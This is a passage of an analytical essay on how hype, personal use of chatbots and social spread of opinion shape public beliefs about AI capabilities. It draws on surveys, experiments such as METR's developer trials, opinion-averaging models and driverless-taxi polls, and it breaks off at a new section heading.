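Critics of hype think coverage makes people overrate AI. Companies need customers and investors to believe in their products, reporters depend on companies for information, and most readers can't check the claims. Gebru and Bender (2026) make this case about the summer of 2026 in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. That summer, AI companies advertised their systems' ability to find security flaws and solve mathematical problems, and the media covered these claims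 prominently. Gebru and Bender argue that poor security was the real cause of a much-discussed hacking incident and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They also object to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. That objection holds whatever the systems can do, but their doubts about the novelty of the mathematics are much harder to defend after November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

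The opposite argument is that coverage makes people underrate AI. AI's failures are funny and easy to check, since anyone can count the Es in "seventeen", but most people have to take its greatest successes on trust because very few can follow, say, a proof in number theory. Talk of a "bubble" may add to the effect. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, described a generative AI boom that was already fading, and readers could easily have concluded that the technology didn't work. But a bubble concerns prices, and a technology can work even when many of its investors lose money, as British railways did in the 1840s.

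The survey evidence for this second argument is thin. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that Swiss people became less willing to accept AI between 2022 and 2023, particularly for decisions such as medical diagnosis. The researchers think stories about hallucinations and bias probably contributed, but they didn't test this, and people can reject AI in medicine without thinking it incompetent. The 51 percent figure in *96% of Americans says they've tried AI; 51% say it's overhyped* (Sellers, 2026) doesn't directly measure beliefs about ability either. "Overhyped" compares AI with its publicity, so someone who judges AI perfectly could agree. The survey's respondents also seem unlike the public, since 96 percent had tried AI, while Rutgers found that only 72 percent of adults had tried a major AI tool.

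If hype has more influence than dismissal, people should overestimate AI, especially on the abilities companies advertise, and those who follow AI news most closely should overestimate it most. If dismissal has more influence, people should underestimate AI, including on tasks that no clip has shown. The public's known errors fit dismissal better on the hardest work, since Americans underrate AI at mathematics and have expected too little progress. They fit hype better on reliability, since 18 percent think a well-written prompt always gets the truth.

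The fact that people underrate AI doesn't show what causes the error, though. People who ignore AI news would also underrate the latest systems, because their information is old. Hype might even be raising estimates that would otherwise be lower. The public's expectations for AI at software and research didn't change between March 2024 and August 2025, even though companies publicised one record after another during that time. Either coverage has little influence on these beliefs or its effects cancel out.

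Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype does harm whether or not its claims are accurate, because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry and spreads AI quickly through other sectors. Green proposes political opposition as the remedy, since teaching people more about AI would leave the industry's power intact. If Green is right, hype could do harm even if a survey showed that the public underrates AI, because the audience that matters most may be investors and officials. Green's argument doesn't settle whether coverage distorts what ordinary people believe.

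A fairly cheap experiment could test how success stories and failure clips shape beliefs about AI. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a week of company success stories, a week of failure clips, both, or unrelated news. They would then ask everyone to guess a named system's success rate on a range of tasks, including some that the material didn't cover. Guesses that are too high on tasks the system does badly would indicate hype, and guesses that are too low on tasks it does well would indicate dismissal. Another group could see the same stories and clips along with the system's actual success rate, to test whether that number is enough to correct the error.

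## What does hands-on use teach people about AI's abilities?

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought people disagreed about AI largely because they had used different products for different things. Many had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes and formed their opinion then. Others paid $200 a month for the newest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples of these models.

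The argument is partly about which product people had tried and when. The free voice assistant's mistakes, for example, were very poor evidence about the paid models of that spring. Karpathy also thought the models had improved far more in technical work, so even someone who paid for the best model might have noticed little progress if they used it for search, writing or advice.

Karpathy based his view on posts in his own feed and had no measurements of what either group believed. He also wrote that the heavy users were the most prone to "AI psychosis", so he did not treat them as the accurate group. A programmer who watches a model finish days' worth of coding may then overrate it as a tax adviser. The economist Ben Moll suspects AI insiders of making much the same mistake.

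### Why checkable work improves fastest

Karpathy's explanation for the uneven progress starts with how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checking program scores each attempt, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This takes an enormous number of attempts, so the scoring has to be cheap, fast and reliable. A computer can test code, compare a maths answer with the known one, or check a formal proof line by line. Nobody has a comparable test for a letter of condolence or for advice about leaving a job. People could score those attempts, but they would be slow and expensive and would often disagree.

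In an earlier essay that The Decoder describes, Karpathy argued that automating a task with this kind of AI depends on whether someone can verify the result, rather than whether they can specify the task. Being able to verify the result also helps users learn what AI can do, because they can see when it is wrong. Programmers therefore see the steepest progress and get the best evidence of it.

Using AI teaches people what it can do only if they try it on enough different tasks, find out when its answers are wrong, and keep up with products that change every few months. Experiments show that people struggle with all three.

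### From one answer to the next

Users can't try an AI system on everything, so they have to guess from the answers they have seen how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. Each participant worked through 15 pairs of questions from two standard tests of language models, which cover 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. The participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 examples.

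For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't revise their estimate. This is often sensible, because a right answer about a television sitcom is no evidence about arithmetic. The team then focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when they would. This model predicted that people would revise their estimate after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. Question difficulty also seemed to matter. People were unlikely to change their estimate for a hard chemistry question after an AI got an easy question about colour right, but were more likely to change it after a wrong answer. This way of judging works much better for people than for AI because, as Kelly and colleagues found, the types of question people find easier tend to be harder for models.

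Correct answers also misled people. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy. People who saw this became more confident that it could identify which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games as punishment, but it got that question wrong. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match, then failed a nearly identical one.

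A more capable model can even leave its user with a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose a student has ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, which is usually the hardest of the three. One model can do only arithmetic. The student notices, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. A stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The student sees it solve the hardest problems, assumes it can do the rest and gives it all 30. It gets 20 right, twice as many as the weaker model, but a third of its answers are wrong. That tradeoff may be good for homework but terrible for designing a bridge.

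Vafa and colleagues tested how well people's guesses about eight models matched what each model could do. For users who hand over any question they think the model will probably get right, GPT-4 matched people's guesses best, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the lowest-scoring model got 0.47. For users who insist on being 99 percent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest. But these scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the team estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could easily be due to chance.

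The low scores of all eight models are a more reliable finding. At the 99 percent threshold, nearly all of the score depends on the questions that a model got wrong. A score below 0.4 means that the team's model of people's guesses predicted they would give those questions a more than 60 percent chance of being answered correctly.

Participants in this experiment saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas real users see hundreds. More evidence may not correct people's estimates, however. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

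### Losing faith after an error

Seeing a system fail can also make people too pessimistic. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied forecasting, where statistical formulas usually beat human judges. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm forecast were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after the same mistake. Experience made their choices worse because they gave too much weight to the algorithm's errors and too little to its better record.

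Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The earlier work they reviewed was mixed. People relied more on friends than on software for book and film recommendations, but they agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer. The preference for algorithms is compatible with Dietvorst's finding if most people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply once they see a mistake. Dietvorst's algorithms were forecasting formulas, though, and chatbot users have much more varied evidence to go on.

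People's judgments of AI also depend on the kind of mistake they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed on a task described as easy than when it failed on one described as hard. This may help explain why a silly answer from a free chatbot can have a lasting effect on someone's opinion.

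### Spotting a wrong answer

Users can learn from an AI's mistake only if they notice it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions, either academic multiple-choice or trivia, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

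The team calculated how often a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Participants who read the models' normal explanations scored 59 or 60 percent. The probability that each model assigned to its own answer was a much better signal, scoring 75 to 78 percent, but users don't normally see it.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, participants also overestimated how likely the multiple-choice answers were to be correct. But Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 55 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. A participant who didn't know how the team had picked the questions might reasonably have expected more.

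When a model's wording matched its internal probability, so that it wrote "I am not sure" about answers with a low probability, participants' confidence followed its accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which one is right.

Outside the laboratory, people can check AI output for mistakes, and many say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least some of the time, and a quarter described comparing the output with other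 sources. These figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how often people check.

Eleven percent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This helps little if readers are as poor at spotting errors as Steyvers and colleagues found. If half of a model's answers were wrong and a reader with a score of 59 percent checked the half that looked least convincing, the reader would catch roughly 56 percent of the errors, compared with 50 percent for checking at random.

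Respondents drew opposite lessons from using AI. Some had caught it inventing references and now checked everything, while others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust it. People who stop checking no longer collect evidence that could change their minds. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)* suggests why people stop checking. Difficulty normally prompts them to check their thinking, and an instant, fluent answer removes that prompt, especially for novices.

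Kelley and colleagues found that AI users and non-users did not differ significantly in how likely they were to think that AI often makes mistakes. But their analysis controlled for how useful and exciting people found AI. Using AI probably affects both opinions, so the analysis would miss anything people learn from use that works by changing them. People who said they were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of thinking it often makes mistakes, compared with people who were not familiar with it.

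*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of 23 people at a German campus, reports a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between how often people believed AI's solution was correct and how often it was, but the figure is unreliable. The calculation uses a 13.0 percent success rate on the hardest problem, which asked for the most profitable mix of two products, while elsewhere the paper reports that 11 out of 23 people, or 47.8 percent, solved it. Using that rate would reduce the gap to 46 points. Both gaps compare the confidence of people who had consulted ChatGPT with the answers of everyone who tried the problem, so neither measures ChatGPT's accuracy.

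### Judging one's own gains

Programmers can quickly find out whether AI's code works, but that doesn't tell them whether it saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each job. When it was, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

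| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it took about 80. Doing the work moved their estimate only 4 of the 43 percentage points needed to match the measured result. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown would put their final estimate off by 22 points.

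Part of the reason may be that each developer did each job only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Developers get no immediate signal that a job took 20 minutes too long, as they do when code fails a test.

The finding about speed is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first experiment finished about 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers about 4 percent faster, although both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI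 and 20 hours by hand.

The developers' forecasts were somewhat informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 12 percent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. If that difference is more than chance, practice had taught them something about which tasks AI speeds up, even if they misjudged by how much.

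Surveys in 2026 produced much larger estimates. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of what they produced, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't really need.

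METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work available, and METR concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

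Still, other evidence also suggests that the gains have become substantial:

- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven staff members finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times faster, and treats this as an upper limit on their real gains.
- Epoch AI examined the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.
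- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

None of these is a controlled comparison, and more code is not the same as more useful software. But a developer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI saved time may well be right today because the tools have improved, without having learned anything.

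### Simple tasks and false savings

Ordinary people make a similar mistake on much smaller tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,691 American participants. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and writing a thank-you message, and a chatbot running GPT-4o appeared below the answer box.

In the first experiment, participants used the chatbot on 47 percent of tasks, while people in a separate sample, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose it for only 33 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how often they use AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because someone can prefer to do a sum alone and still try a chatbot that is on the page.

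The results on time are stronger. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take, and the team timed another sample doing them.

| | Predicted (seconds) | Actual (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take them alone, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected. On the easiest versions, AI slowed people down from 60 seconds to 70. Across all the tasks, people spent an average of 49 seconds writing a prompt and another 38 dealing with the reply. They may have thought only about how long the chatbot would take to answer and forgotten about the typing and reading. They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, mainly because they expected doing the tasks alone to be harder than it was.

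The participants were paid to do trivial tasks with an older model, and each task takes under five minutes. AI could save someone hours on a longer job, such as summarising a 200-page report. Still, the experiment suggests that people who find AI useful for long jobs may also use it for short ones without noticing that it slows them down.

### When practice helps and when it only reassures

The third experiment by Yu and colleagues is the most direct test of whether use corrects these errors. It randomly assigned people to do two tasks with the chatbot or two without it, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. The people who had started with the chatbot were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone,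 although on average this was true.

The effect on their beliefs was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, measured within a few minutes of use. It may not last, and part of the extra use could be habit. But random assignment rules out the selection effects that weaken most other comparisons between users and non-users. The participants also got no feedback that could have corrected them, since the researchers timed them with a hidden clock and nobody told them how long the tasks took the other way.

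People can also misjudge their own learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a study of students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model and later did worse in an exam without it, but didn't recognise the decline. The model's help probably made their practice work look better than their understanding was. The paper also tested giving learners feedback on their own use of AI, and reports that this reduced how much of the thinking they handed over.

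Using AI is therefore most likely to improve people's judgment of it when they soon see whether its output was right, as a programmer does when a test fails or a bookkeeper does when the accounts don't balance. It also helps if someone points out the less obvious errors. Without such feedback, people become familiar with the product but learn little about its accuracy. This could explain why the daily users in the Rutgers survey felt much more knowledgeable than others but scored about the same.

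Users can get some feedback on AI's abilities by testing it themselves. They can ask it questions from a field they know well and check the answers, though this shows its error rate only in that field, because its abilities are uneven. They can also do about one job in ten without AI and compare how long jobs take with and without it, choosing the jobs at random, as Becker and colleagues did. Choosing by preference would bias the comparison, since people tend to use AI for the jobs that suit it.

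### How long a lesson lasts

A correct lesson about AI can go out of date within months. A developer like those in METR's trial who concluded in spring 2025 that AI slowed them down would have been right then, but probably wrong by the end of the year. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every 128 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold per year. The benchmark uses tidy test tasks, and performance on messier work may improve more slowly, but a user's impression of AI's programming ability from last winter is still likely to be far too low.

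Long experience with AI can make people's judgments of it less accurate. Suppose AI's success rate on some job rises steadily from 40 to 90 percent over a year. Someone who tries it twice a week throughout will see it succeed about 65 percent of the time, and will badly underrate its current ability if they give every attempt equal weight. A newcomer who made ten attempts in the final week will have seen about nine successes.

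Users can also easily miss changes in a product. A company can replace the model behind a familiar name, as OpenAI did with its voice assistant in July, and a user who gave up on it in June has no reason to try it again. Habits of checking an AI's work stay useful much longer than estimates of how often it succeeds, because running the code or opening the cited source helps as much with a new model as with the old one.

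As systems improve, people also learn less from ordinary use about how they fail. Someone who tries a system ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if it fails 20 percent of the time, but only about a 10 percent chance if it fails 1 percent of the time. To tell whether a system fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand, a user would have to check several hundred answers, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

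## Does what users learn spread to people who do not use AI?

Researchers have hardly tested whether AI users pass on what they learn to people who don't use AI. A direct test would give randomly chosen people access to an AI system, then ask their friends without access to guess how often it succeeds, but nobody appears to have published one. The available evidence is indirect and comes from a mathematical model of how opinions spread, polls from the years when chatbot use grew quickly, surveys about driverless taxis, and studies of how people learn about AI from each other. It suggests that confidence in a technology spreads to people who can watch it working, but offers little sign that accurate beliefs about its abilities spread too.

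### What has to happen

Users can pass on accurate knowledge about AI to non-users only if they have it and mention it. The non-user also has to believe them over people who are less well informed, and the information has to still be true when the non-user hears it.

Many users have little to pass on, since daily users scored barely better than other people on the Rutgers knowledge test. Non-users also can't easily tell which users are well informed. Confidence, the most obvious clue, is unreliable because those daily users were also far surer than other people that they understood AI. A bookkeeper who checks every figure that AI produces may sound no more certain than a colleague who has never checked one, so asking how someone knows is a better test than how sure they sound.

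What non-users hear from users may also be out of date, because a correct lesson about AI can become wrong within months. A user might notice that the tools have improved, but a non-user has to hear it from someone else.

### Averaging other people's views

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how people influence each other. Everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own estimate and those of the people they listen to. The weights are fixed and show how much they trust each person.

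Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time, but users believe the figure is 70 percent and non-users believe it is 40. Users listen only to each other, while non-users move a tenth of the way towards the users' view in each round. After *t* rounds, non-users believe the success rate is 70 − 30 × 0.9^*t* percent, which is about 52 after five rounds and 59.5 after ten. Non-users become more accurate, but their estimate can never pass 70 because each new estimate is an average of their previous one and the users'. They therefore move towards the users' underestimate, not the true rate of 80.

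Non-users learn more slowly if they know few users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 66 percent of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. If people talked only to others of their own age, an older non-user would hear from users about a third as often as a younger one. In the table, younger non-users therefore move 10 percent of the way towards the users' view in each round, and older ones move 3.5 percent. The table shows what each group believes after ten rounds, first if the system never changes and then if its success rate and the users' estimate both rise by one point per round.

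| | Success rate stays at 80% | Success rate rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Users believe | 70 | 80 |
| Younger non-users believe | 59.5 | 63 |
| Older non-users believe | 49 | 50 |

When the system improves, older non-users still underestimate it by 40 points after ten rounds, as much as they did at the start, even though they learned something in every round. Younger non-users end up underestimating it by 27 points, compared with about 20 if the system hadn't changed.

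The example assumes that users ignore what non-users think. If users also moved a twentieth of the way towards the non-users' view in each round, everyone would eventually agree on 60 percent. Conversation would then make non-users more accurate and users less accurate.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when this kind of averaging leads a large society to the truth. In their model, people start with independent, noisy estimates of the true value, some too high and others too low. All opinions converge to the truth if, and only if, the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows. For example, if 1,000 people are each wrong by about 20 points in random directions and have equal influence, their final estimate will typically be wrong by less than one point. If one of them has 30 percent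 of the total influence, it will typically be wrong by about six points, and adding a million more people won't help while that person keeps the same share.

Beliefs about AI break both of these conditions. A few people have a lot of influence, including the company executives whom reporters quote and Husk, the TikTok user who films ChatGPT failing. People's errors aren't independent, because people read the same headlines and try the same free products. In the worked example everyone starts below 80, so averaging can't bring them up to 80. Agreement isn't a sign of accuracy, since Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly people approach a consensus is unrelated to whether it is true.

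Many people have no opinion about AI, which may also make it harder for accurate views to spread. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends DeGroot's model to include people who start without an opinion. A network that would find the truth in the original model may fail to find it in this one, and according to a 2016 draft of the paper, the final view may reflect only a fraction of the information people started with. The first opinion to reach many undecided people gains influence because they adopt it and pass it on. This could matter for AI, since about a third of Americans in the 2025 Wisconsin survey had no view on whether a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer.

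### Did non-users' beliefs change as AI use grew?

If users' knowledge spreads, non-users should have become better at judging what AI can do as the number of users grew. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. The true rise is probably a little larger, because Pew first asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and later asked whether they use one.

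But Pew didn't ask in its 2026 survey what people think AI can do, and no published poll seems to have tracked non-users' beliefs about this over those years. YouGov's polls of the whole public show almost no change between March 2024 and August 2025 in how well people expected AI to perform compared with professionals. This is weak evidence that what users learn doesn't spread, because the polls measured expectations and ended before the biggest advances. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that the share of users who thought AI models were smarter than themselves rose from 49 percent in early 2025 to 56 percent in May 2026, while the share of adults using AI weekly rose from 52 to 65 percent. They published no matching figure for non-users.

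Averages for the whole public can't fill this gap, because they also change when people become users. In the earlier worked example, users are at 70 and non-users at 40. If the share of users rises from 33 to 49 percent and new users adopt the views of existing ones, the public's average estimate rises by about five points, even if the remaining non-users learn nothing.

Comparing non-users in 2024 with non-users in 2026 has the opposite problem. People who hear good things about AI from friends may try it, and pollsters then count them as users. The remaining non-users are people whom nobody persuaded, so non-users could appear to have learned nothing even if word of mouth had changed many people's minds. A pollster could avoid both problems by surveying the same people every few months, including those who start using AI.

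Pew's figures show that more non-users now know chatbots exist. About 30 percent of adults had heard nothing about chatbots in August 2024, compared with 13 percent in February 2026. Assuming that everyone who uses a chatbot has heard of one, the share of non-users who had heard nothing fell from about 45 percent to 25 percent. They could as easily have heard about chatbots from television as from friends.

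Non-users have also heard about some of AI's faults. Most gave possible inaccuracies as a reason for not using chatbots, although they can't have learned about them from their own use. In the Google and Ad Council survey, users and non-users were about equally likely to think AI often makes mistakes, after allowing for how useful and exciting they found it. Either users told non-users about the mistakes, or both groups heard the same stories about made-up references.

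Most non-users will probably keep relying on other people's accounts. About seven in ten told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use one. People who aren't interested in AI are unlikely to ask a friend how well it works.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide a better test because they operate in only some cities. We can compare people who have ridden in one, people who live near them but haven't, and people elsewhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

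Crash data also provide a check on people's beliefs. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

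Three surveys compare people who have ridden in driverless cars with people who haven't. J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) covers 773 people in five cities with a driverless ride service and 3,000 people nationwide. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) uses the same Pew survey as Gottfried and colleagues. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) uses a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March.

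| Survey and answer | Riders (%) | Local non-riders (%) | Non-riders nationwide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.D. Power: confident in riding | 76 | 34 | 20 |
| Bishop: extremely or very comfortable riding | 40 | – | 5 |
| Batur and Pendyala: somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72 | – | 21 |

Only J.D. Power separated local non-riders from other non-riders. Local non-riders were 14 points more confident than non-riders nationwide, a quarter of the gap between non-riders nationwide and riders. It looks as if some of the riders' confidence spread to them, but they qualified for the survey only if they had seen a driverless taxi in operation, so they may have been more interested in the cars than their neighbours were. People in Phoenix or San Francisco may also have been keener on new technology than people elsewhere before the taxis arrived.

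Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* supports the idea that local people who haven't ridden in driverless taxis have also become more favourable to them. It reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in which 52 percent of those in Waymo's service areas thought driverless taxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. Riders alone can't explain the gap. Even if a tenth of local residents had ridden in one and all of them were in favour, about 47 percent of the rest would also have to be in favour to reach 52 percent.

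Support for driverless passenger service among San Francisco voters also rose, from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) by the local advocacy group GrowSF. National confidence in self-driving vehicles barely changed. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts its confidence index at 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. The two polls asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that something local caused the change in San Francisco.

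Local people may have become more favourable to self-driving cars because they see ordinary trips as well as failures, while people in cities without the service see only clips of the failures. San Franciscans have watched hundreds of Waymos stall at intersections during a power cut, and clips of the cars' mistakes still spread online. Even so, in a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll republished by Mass Transit, 42 percent of the city's voters called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 percent reacted negatively.

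### Confidence spreads more easily than accuracy

Most of these questions measure comfort, trust or support. The few that come closer to measuring what people think the cars can do give much weaker evidence of spread. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May. Only 9 percent thought driverless cars were safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, compared with 27 percent for private cars. The crash study suggests that Waymo's cars, at least, are safer than private cars, but it came out two months after the survey ended. Until then, residents had mostly the company's own safety claims to rely on.

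The county is also a rough test of whether what riders learn spreads locally, because it is far larger than the area Waymo serves. LAist describes Waymos as seeming to be everywhere in many parts of Los Angeles, but only 5 percent of county residents had used one in the past year. Many of the others probably see the cars no more often than people in cities without the service.

Residents did rate driverless cars higher in one respect, with 23 percent considering them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for services with a driver, such as Uber. Anyone can see that removing the driver removes the risk of being harassed by one, but establishing crash rates takes data from millions of miles of driving.

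Even riders can't learn these rates from their rides. Waymo's cars had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, roughly one every 780,000 miles. A person who travelled ten miles a week in them would wait about 1,500 years, on average, to be in a crash, compared with nearly 500 years in a car driven by a person. Both kinds of car would therefore seem safe to nearly every passenger. Riders do learn whether the car obeys traffic laws and handles normal traffic, and they rated it highly on both in J.D. Power's study. They may then tell their friends that it is safer than a human driver. The data support that claim, but their own rides are almost no evidence for it.

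If local people were learning the actual safety record, opinion should be most favourable where the record is best, but the available polls don't show that pattern. In June 2026, Fox 4's *Poll* (2026) reported that 36 percent of people in Austin considered the cars safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston. Waymo had been operating in Austin for longer, which fits the idea that familiarity increases confidence. But Austin is the one city in the crash study where Waymo did no better than human drivers, and opinion there was still much more favourable than in Los Angeles. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two polls asked different questions and the Texas poll was sponsored by a campaign group that wants stricter rules for the cars.

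National polls also show a gap between knowing about the technology and thinking it works. According to JD Power, the share of American vehicle owners who correctly identified full automation rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2026, while the confidence index stayed the same. In Gallup polls reported by the Miami Herald, the share of people who expected driverless cars to be common soon rose from 19 percent in 2018 to 31 percent, but the share who considered them the safest option fell from 18 to 13 percent.

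Chatbots are probably harder than driverless taxis to learn about without using them. Anyone near a driverless car on a public road can see how it drives. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a study of travellers' views of driverless taxis, more than 76 percent of respondents said that seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust in them. People use chatbots on their own screens, so non-users don't get a similar view of ordinary conversations and have to rely more on users' accounts and viral clips.

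The chance of knowing someone who has ridden in a self-driving car also depends on age and education. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 percent of Americans aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. If everyone's friends were their own age, a person with 20 friends would have about a 94 percent chance of knowing a rider if they were in the younger group, and about a 20 percent chance if they were in the older group. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, so some social circles contain many riders and others almost none. The gaps are smaller for chatbots. Nearly a quarter of people over 65 use them, so most older non-users probably know at least one user, though that person may not use AI for anything difficult.

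### Learning from colleagues, family and classmates

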